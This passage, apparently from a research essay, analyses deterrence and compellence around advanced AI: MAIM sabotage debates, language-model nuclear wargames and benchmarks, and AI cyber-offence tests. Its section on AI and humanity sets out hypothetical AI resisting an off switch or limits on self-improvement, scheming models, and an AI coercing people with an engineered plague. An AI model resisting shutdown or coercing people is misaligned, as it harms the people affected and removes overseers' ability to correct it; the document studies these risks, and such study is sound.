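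*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), made a similar objection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat can be useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but slowing a rival down achieves less than deterring it.

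Sabotage may also be less effective than the 90% in the example. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider attacks, which would make escalation more likely.

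It may also be unclear when a project crosses the line. MIRI points out that AI speeds up AI research by degrees, and that a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A developer could so approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, much like Schelling's child edging into the water. A rival would need inspections to notice. MIRI considers this circular, because the rival is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but can't tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

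Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems eager to test that threshold. But this argument is most persuasive for a single large attack, whereas a state that wants to build superintelligence can take small steps and see whether anyone reacts to each one.

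Critics and supporters also disagree about who the challenger is. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat is self-defence rather than aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance of power.

Each side relies on a different baseline. The saboteur is defending the status quo if that means a world in which no state dominates the rest, but is trying to change it if it means the expected course of AI research, in which companies keep building better systems. States have not settled what they owe each other. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to change. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, observes that missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far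 outside present norms, while cyberattacks are already common.

Delaney divides the prediction that sabotage will restrain AI into three claims, using China as the saboteur. The claims are that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that China will act on that fear, and that the United States will back down. Delaney gives these probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, so the chance that all three hold is about 25%. The last claim most resembles compellence, because the United States would have to slow down a programme it already had.

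Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state developing advanced AI as the challenger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller treats that state as the defender and its AI programme as the thing to protect. The state could deter attacks by protecting its data centres, threatening to retaliate or reassuring rivals, for example by sharing technology. Retaliation would be a poor deterrent against covert sabotage, since the victim might not know whom to punish.

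Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could attack first and escape retaliation. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making their own harder to destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making AI infrastructure more resilient rather than disrupting technological progress.

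These plans conflict with MAIM in practice as well as in theory. A data centre that can survive an attack helps protect an AI programme, but it weakens the threat on which MAIM depends. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over a race, warns that the situation would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that only the threat of missile strikes was left.

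### Things nobody holds yet

Unlike a data centre, the metals in most asteroids and the wealth that future economic growth will create have no owner yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, and governments disagree about who may own what is mined there.

When a resource has no holder, the baselines do little to settle who should get it. Nobody had it in the past, whoever reaches it first will probably keep it, and the two sides can dispute what each is owed. In Christiano's example, the majority with 99% of the world might propose dividing new resources in proportion to existing holdings, while the minority might propose equal shares. Each could accuse the other of trying to take its rightful share, though neither would lose anything it already had.

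Suppose two sides want the same asteroid, and one warns the other to keep away or face an attack. The warning looks like deterrence, because the other side can comply by doing nothing. But the other side can issue the same warning, and then they are in a game of chicken.

When two sides want an unclaimed asteroid, each should accept almost as much risk as if it already owned it, but has less reason to expect the other to give way. Neither side has built its plans around the asteroid, and a convention that favours the owner can't help when there is no owner. Each side may still come to think of the asteroid as its own and become more stubborn, like Davies's butterflies in their patch of sunlight.

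The first side to build a mine on the asteroid becomes its holder and gains the advantages of not having to act. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, and a reckless side can hurry more. The winner could also block every route to the asteroid and then sell access. If the baseline is the loser's position before the race, this is an ordinary offer, because the loser is no worse off. Kiener reports that the philosopher David Zimmerman thought such an offer could still be coercive, because the party making it is preventing the other from doing better. Zimmerman's example was an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while stopping them from looking for work elsewhere.

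If states agree early enough on who owns an unclaimed resource, they can avoid a race to seize it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states rights over the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of their shores, including resources that nobody had yet found. A state defending its zone can therefore point to an agreed boundary. This works less well where zones overlap or a powerful state rejects the rules, as in the South China Sea.

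### Holdings and shares

A party can keep everything it has and still end up with a small share of the total. Suppose one party stays at 99 units while its rival starts with 1 unit and doubles its holdings every period by using resources nobody owned.

| Periods passed | Holder's units | Rival's units | Holder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 93% |
| 5 | 99 | 32 | 76% |
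| 6 | 99 | 64 | 61% |
| 7 | 99 | 128 | 44% |
| 10 | 99 | 1,024 | 9% |

The holder's share falls below half in the seventh period, although nobody has threatened the holder or taken anything from it. If the holder grew by 50% each period, this would take 16 periods. To keep its share at 99%, the holder would have to grow as fast as its rival.

If the holder only needs its 99 units to live on, it is as well off after ten periods as it was at the start, but if it wants influence over decisions that depend on relative power, it has lost most of what it had. Christiano began with Taylor's argument, which was about the second case because it concerned how much influence humans would have over the future.

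A holder that uses threats to preserve its share has to make its rival stop growing. This is compellence, even if the holder thinks it is defending its position. The holder has to decide how much growth to allow and convince the rival that it will not lower that limit later. It also has a reason to act early, because the rival is weakest at the beginning.

This can make even a cautious holder dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people. In its model of the standoff, a state that waits keeps what it has, so it should strike first only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is what the state loses by trying,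 whether or not the strike succeeds. If π is one half, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 1,020.

Under the same model, a state has much less reason to wait in a race to AGI. If its rival succeeds, the state is left with almost nothing, and if the rival loses control of its AI, the disaster harms both. Suppose that in the example the state would lose 500 instead of nothing by waiting. The prize would then have to be worth only 20 to justify a strike with the same odds and damage.

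How much a holder loses by waiting depends partly on whether a rival with a much larger share can take its holdings. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a state conquer a well-prepared nuclear power. The weaker state could use decoys, move its missiles and disconnect its weapons from outside networks, and its rival could never test a disarming attack before launching it. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can fall far behind and still keep its territory and government.

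Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident, because they think a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overcome nuclear deterrence. A holder that agrees with them will see its rival's growth as a threat to its 99 units as well as to its share. Mueller warns that such beliefs could lead to an attack even if they are wrong.

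## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers can rerun a simulated nuclear crisis with different choices, which is impossible with a real one such as the Cuban missile crisis. Some have let language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make the decisions for both sides. In the simulation that attracted the most attention, one model lost repeatedly while it held back, then won most of its games once it began to escalate. This seems to count against a defender that refuses to match its opponent, though the result depended heavily on how the game awarded territory.

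### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while the other had a larger army. Payne made the first state the aggressor in every game and the second the defender.

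On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Each option had a number that the models did not see. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions counted as 0, a full conventional assault as 80, a nuclear threat as 350, a tactical nuclear strike as 450 and full-scale nuclear war as 1,000. The side that chose the option with the higher number gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. A five-point lead in territory won the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

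Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had an announced deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The wins and losses below exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% |
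| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline. Its highest move in a game was typically 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was typically 900, between threatening the opponent's cities and preparing to strike them. All six of its wins came in games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, that would have happened only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in several other ways, and Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of those differences.

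In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", so it made a limited nuclear strike and won. The deadline left it with little to lose, because it already expected defeat and a strike could not make its result in the game any worse.

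No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The closest they came was returning their forces to where they had started, which they did in about 7% of moves.

### What happened after a threat

The models made 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". After 77 of them (27%), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn. Payne counts the rest as failures, even when the opponent stayed at the same level of escalation.

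That is a reasonable test of compellence but a poor one of deterrence. If a state warns its enemy not to use nuclear weapons, and the enemy continues a conventional attack without using them, the warning may have worked but would count as a failure. Payne also does not report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so it is hard to tell whether the threats made any difference.

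GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to back them up. In one game, it threatened "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. On the same turn, Claude made a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's actions matched its threats more closely, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 29% of 34 threats.

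Payne has published conflicting figures for how often opponents de-escalated after nuclear use. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay for King's College London, he wrote that they did so 25% of the time when a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the full study, however, 25% is the rate for 268 moves at any nuclear level, including announcements and deployments. For tactical use and above, a table gives 14% (four of 28 cases), while the text gives 18%, which would be five of 28. The essay therefore seems to apply the 25% to the wrong group of moves, and the figure for nuclear use should be 14% or 18%.

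Even the lower figure needs care. The 28 moves include threats against cities, because these rank above a tactical strike on the scale. They exclude any move that ended the game, including nuclear strikes that won it outright, because the opponent had no next turn in which to respond.

Payne concludes that nuclear weapons worked mainly as tools of compellence, because they gained territory but rarely made opponents back down. The essay also describes compellence as "taking territory". In Schelling's terms, taking territory is brute force, because it does not depend on what the opponent decides. Judging by the same figures, compellence as Schelling defines it seems to have usually failed too, and the winners apparently took what they wanted.

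### Could a restrained defender have won?

A defender in Payne's game cannot keep its territory by staying where it is. If the opponent makes a nuclear threat and the defender responds with a full conventional defence, the opponent gains land because its move has the higher number. In a real crisis, a threat moves a border only if the other side gives way.

The game also penalizes nuclear war too lightly. Its rules treat nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. A player that launches alone can win. GPT-5.2 won this way twice against Gemini, after random accidents turned its smaller nuclear moves into full-scale attacks. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' armed forces, but a player that is hit can at worst lose the game, which also happens if it loses too much territory. When yielding and catastrophe are equally bad, the defender's limit on acceptable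 risk, *V*/*C*, is 100%, so a player that cares only about winning has little reason to hold back.

The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, the players were told that allies would reconsider their commitments if the players backed down or appeared weak. In another, they were told that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Deterrence depends on the target being safe if it does nothing, and in this scenario both sides were told they would not be safe.

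The designated aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both roles were equally likely to win, the aggressor would win at least 10 games about 41% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of an advantage for either role. The roles were also blurred. The two sides started level or nearly level, and in one scenario the supposed aggressor was told that it was the established power and that a rising state was challenging it. In another game, GPT-5.2 played the aggressor but declared that its aim was "restoration of the status quo ante".

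Accidents pushed the games further towards nuclear war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. A single step could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical nuclear strike. The program made these replacements on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate and that the published totals include them. It also points out that aggression was correlated with winning in this game.

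King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that willingness to escalate often mattered more than capability. The game's rules made that result almost inevitable, so the simulation is better evidence of how the models treated a restrained opponent. GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had threatened, and Claude treated this as a sign of weak resolve. A defender with a reputation for never acting may therefore invite challenges from an AI, just as it might from a government. The defender could avoid that reputation by reliably resisting attacks without raising the stakes, but the game cannot test this because a defender that resists at a lower level of escalation loses ground.

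Restraint sometimes worked. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When Claude played itself, the game ended in seven turns. In the scenario with a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude treated the intelligence as doubtful and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then built up pressure gradually and won. These are single games, so they show only that such outcomes were possible.

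A fairer test would give the defender something that it keeps unless the challenger actually takes it, and would count nuclear war as a disaster for both sides.

### Changing what the players want

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes wargames that turned out very differently. League and Dawson both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, which had a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list.

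In the first version, there were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The two states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The new instruction made Red want to change the status quo, while the new weapons had only made it stronger. This suggests that wanting to change the status quo mattered more than being able to. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They do not name the models they used or report which side fired first or who won, so their games cannot show whether Blue would have done better by matching Red or by refusing to.

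League and Dawson also do not know why their first two versions were so much calmer than Payne's games. The players' freedom to set their own goals or the lack of a menu might explain it. Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves. The nuclear policy experts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed the models' training text, which contains far more writing about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson propose separating these explanations by running one version of one model through a single scenario a few hundred times, with and without a menu and with and without an assigned goal.

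More runs would not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a biased model to reweighing a steak while the butcher rests a thumb on the scale. In their simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. A model may similarly repeat what it has read about the Cold War when it plays a state that resembles the Soviet Union.

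When players describe their own moves, somebody has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns of "escalation-through-adjudication" when a language model decides. If the model rules that a border patrol has started a battle, the crisis escalates even though neither player wanted it to. Matlin argues that no wargame run with language models should inform policy until someone has made a case for its safety that others can check.

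### Asking for one decision at a time

A simpler method is to describe a crisis and ask a model what to do next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight models from American and Chinese developers. Its 151 scenarios include 76 about escalation, in which a nuclear-armed state can decline to escalate, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which country made the decision and asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

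In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose to use them most often, at 1.9%, but also chose no escalation most often, at 58%.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached tactical nuclear use or higher in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark. Part of the difference arises because a game gives the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, a game in which two players made 16 decisions each would have a 48% chance of at least one nuclear use. That is still far below the 95% of games in which Payne reported tactical nuclear use.

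The benchmark also has no opponent gaining territory and no approaching defeat. Jensen and colleagues did test some of the pressure in Payne's scenarios by adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest effect on any model. The effect was not statistically significant for five of the eight models.

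The country the models advised mattered more. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since some states openly plan to threaten nuclear use early in a war.

The models were often inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 42%. An opponent would struggle to predict what such a model would do if attacked, or to trust its promise of restraint. More consistent models are not necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent in the escalation scenarios and chose nuclear use most often.

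The benchmark cannot show whether a threat works, because nobody responds to it. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, though that crisis had no nuclear options. Scale AI helped build the benchmark, and its summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear advice.

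### Other models and other wording

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation with five models, all now long out of date. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions by appealing to deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

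The language of the question can also affect what models recommend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent asked whether the cultural associations a language carries in training data can make models more restrained. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese rather than English.

Few results exist for the latest models. The most recent come from *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test published on a personal blog. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians in the player's country. The player can prevent this only by destroying the battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian, 21 when they came from an invented country and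 none when they were American.

Fitoussi also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play each side of a confrontation between China and the United States, changing only the names. The model struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States and in none when it played China. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5. Refusing to strike is not clearly wrong when the same number of people would die either way, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to defend its own side depended heavily on who was attacking.

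## Can an AI protect human holdings by deterrence alone?

In Payne's games, a defender could not keep its territory by staying where it was. An AI that protects what people already own should usually be better placed, because land, money and data centres stay with their owners until someone takes them. The AI would only have to make attacking a bad choice, not demand anything, and it might manage this without being as reckless as its opponents.

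That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The opponent would lose something by attacking that it values more than what it could take.
2. The defender can detect an attack and tell who made it.
3. Both sides know what belongs to whom.
4. The opponent believes that the defender will respond.
5. If deterrence fails, people survive and can still respond.

### What the opponent has to lose

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with theirs. He uses a model from political science in which two sides either fight over a pot of resources or divide it. If the AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the pot, fighting would get it *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot on average. With even odds and 20% destruction, that is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

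An AI that already had 45% would therefore keep the peace, but one that had 1% would fight, even if it wasn't reckless. To keep the other 99%, people would have to lower the AI's chance of winning (denial) or increase the damage a war would do (punishment). With even odds, a war would have to destroy 98% of everything before the AI preferred its 1%. If a war would destroy only 20%, the AI's chance of winning would have to be 1.25% or less. Denial is the better option, because punishment on the necessary scale would leave little to protect.

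People with 99% of the resources would probably start with good odds of winning a conflict. But Goldstein expects the odds to move in AI's favour, perhaps suddenly, as developers train larger models and AI helps to design its successors. An agreement that suits both sides now may not suit the AI in a year. People might therefore attack before the AI grows stronger, and the AI might attack first because it expects them to. An off switch or a limit on self-improvement would slow the change, but the AI would have reason to resist either, since either would weaken it in every later dispute.

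Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AI systems would each do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would be damaging. They propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights companies have, such as making contracts and owning property. *Beyond Control* makes a similar case, partly because an AI with property has something to lose.

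In Goldstein's model, giving an AI property could help a lot to prevent war. If a war would destroy 20% of the pot, an AI that owned 10% of the pot would keep the peace unless its chance of winning was above 12.5%. For an AI that owned 1%, that threshold would be only 1.25%. Giving property achieved little against a minority that threatened to destroy the world, because that minority could hope to win without a fight. An AI could also spend its property preparing for war, however, which would improve its chance of winning.

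Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a smaller-scale proposal in which a developer could offer a scheming model money or computing power to do its job honestly or turn itself in. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that a misaligned model might prefer such a deal.

One reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the forum post in which Goldstein introduced his paper, doubted that bargaining is the right way to think about the problem. The reader had always pictured an AI catastrophe as a disaster like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein accepts that his model does not cover AI that is vastly stronger than people. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting.

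### Knowing who attacked and what they took

A defender can punish only an attacker it can identify. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that attackers are combining widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models. If many people can run the same attack, the method reveals little about who ran it. A defender that punishes on weak evidence may hit an innocent party, and an opponent could exploit this by making its attack look like someone else's.

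If people let AI systems run more and more of their companies and public services, they may lose control of those institutions without anyone seizing them and without a clear moment when the loss began. No register records who has influence over a government in the way that a land register records who owns a field.

Clear boundaries also help to keep a war small once it has started. In an example from Goldstein, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore better only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

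Human armies have some reason to spare civilians because each side has civilians of its own. AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating boundaries deliberately, for example by giving AI systems Antarctica as a territory. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists" for attacks. A list could match each human city with a group of computers that the AI would lose if it attacked that city. This would work only if the AI could not move to other computers first.

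### Which of the holder's advantages carry over to AI

Several of the reasons holders have an advantage would apply to AI without much change. A challenger would still have to set a deadline and keep up the pressure, while the holder could wait. "Leave this alone" would still be a clearer instruction than "give me a fair share". An AI whose plans relied on its present resources would have more at stake than a challenger managing without them, and an AI that expected further demands would have reason to refuse the first.

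Software could remove one of the challenger's difficulties. Schelling struggled to find real examples of pressure that stops automatically when the target complies, but a program could check for compliance and then shut itself down.

An AI may not share human loss aversion. A model trained on human writing might imitate it, but an AI could also give equal weight to gains and losses. Deterring such an AI from seizing Schaub's island would take as large a threat as making it hand the island over. The AI would be harder to deter than a loss-averse government and no easier to compel.

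A convention that owners fight and intruders retreat is also less reliable, because an AI trained on human writing would probably know who owned what but might not expect the owner to fight.

### Commitments that others can inspect

A government can promise not to make further demands, but others cannot inspect its intentions. AI systems may be able to offer better evidence. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of an AI that deploys another system bound to instructions that others can audit. A challenger might use this to prove that it would stop after its first demand. That would make compellence easier, because the holder would have less reason to fear further demands.

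Inspection could also help a defender show that it will refuse. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents that commit to programs that bargain for them, and each program can respond to what the other contains. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if the two sides disagree. Against this program, a defender that would give in loses everything, one that insists on half gets half, and one that insists on 70% ends up in a fight.

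Two agents that can bind themselves firmly can lock themselves into a war that neither wanted. DiGiovanni adds that an agent might choose not to learn about the other's commitments, to show that those commitments cannot influence it. This is like closing your eyes in a game of chicken, and the other driver might do the same. The model includes only two agents, so it leaves out any reputation that a defender might gain by refusing to give in.

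*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems. In the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton warns that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. The same failures could occur between people who use narrow but powerful AI tools.

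If an AI's owners can switch it off, an opponent may expect them to do so before it carries out a dangerous threat. But if they cannot, they will have no way to stop it after a false alarm. This problem is smaller when the threatened response is one the owners would still want after an attack, such as cutting off the attacker's computer access.

### A plague that spares its maker

Brinkmanship depends on a danger that both sides share, but an AI that threatened people with an engineered plague might not be in danger itself. Goldstein points out that biological weapons may have no effect on AI, so people could not respond with the same kind of threat.

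In Christiano's example, a minority that destroyed the world would lose its own 1%. An AI that killed everyone with a plague could keep its 1% and take the other 99%. It would not need to be reckless to carry out the threat, because it would get more that way than by accepting the even split it had demanded. People would have good reason to believe the threat, but very little reason to believe that the AI would leave them alone if they gave in.

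The AI might hold back because it needed people. Christiano noted that AI depends on complex infrastructure. If people run the power stations and chip factories, a plague that killed them could eventually stop the AI too. This protection would weaken as machines took over the work.

The AI might also fear retaliation by an aligned AI, which would also survive the plague and could attack the plague's maker after the people it served had died. The aligned AI might see no point in retaliating by then, so it would have to commit itself beforehand and convince its opponent that it would follow through. But it could threaten only the opponent's computers, and would not have to be willing to harm the people it was protecting.

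The premise that people survive is the hardest to do without, because nobody can bring back a population the way a state can retake an island or a company can restore a database from a backup.

Threats that don't involve a plague can also be one-sided. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discuss how the world might reach a very good future even if few possible futures are that good. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* explains one of their worries, that some groups might bind themselves to produce things others consider bad unless the others hand over resources. Such threats might be quite hard to prevent, and if people fail to prevent them, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. A group that did not mind what it was threatening to produce would lose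 only the resources it spent producing it.

### Three opponents

Suppose an opponent would gain 10 from a successful attack, and punishment would take away everything it had before. If the defender identifies half of all attackers and punishes half of those, it punishes one attack in four. The table shows the chance of success above which the opponent does better by attacking.

| Opponent | Punishment is certain | Punishment follows one attack in four | Punishment follows one failed attack in four |
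|---|---|---|---|
| Has 40 and values it | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Has only 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Does not mind losing what it has | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column covers attacks that leave the defender unable to respond if they succeed, as a plague might.

Punishment works well against an opponent that has 40 and values it. As long as the defender can still respond afterwards, even an attack certain to succeed is not worthwhile for the opponent. Denial also works, and it need not be very reliable. If the opponent threatens a shared disaster instead of attacking, the defender can usually refuse, because the opponent would rather keep its 40. Matching the threat might also work, but a defender that can safely refuse has little reason to take the extra risk.

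An opponent with only 1 to lose is more likely to gamble. Refusing its demands protects the holdings if no disaster follows, but may not stop it from trying. Punishment can take very little from it, and matching its threats adds a lot of danger for the defender but hardly any for the opponent. The defender must therefore rely mainly on denial. Even if punishment is certain, the defender must keep the opponent's chance of success at or below 10% to deter it. Giving the opponent more to lose would also help. If it had 5 instead of 1, certain punishment would deter it unless its chance of success was above 50%.

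When the opponent is indifferent to destruction, punishment does not deter it and matching its threats only makes a disaster more likely. The defender may still be right to refuse a demand if the risk is small enough, but refusing will not deter the opponent from carrying out its threat. The defender can rely only on denial, which has to work every time unless the defender can also take away the opponent's means to try again.

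There may be few indifferent AI systems, since an AI with almost any goal would mind losing the means to achieve it. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that rational agents with completely opposed goals would still prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight. The exception is an agent that values the other side's losses for their own sake, and so may prefer to fight.

### Can a defender stop the attacks?

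Some of the best recent evidence on denial comes from computer security, and much of it favours attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

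Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important limits of the test. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences, but no security team was watching and responding. The result therefore does not show whether an alert defender could have stopped the models or identified who was behind them. But the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the test showed.

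Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that some targets were still too difficult for that model. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but on none of the most difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

Low costs help attackers by letting them keep trying. At $168 a time, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. If the attempts are independent, a defence that stops 95% of them still has a 95% chance of failing at least once. A defender that learned from each attempt would do better.

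Defenders can use AI too, but not as freely. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, while a defender's AI often gets no clear signal of success (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He adds that the defender's AI works on live systems, so a faulty repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. He thinks people still have to weigh each action, which slows the defence.

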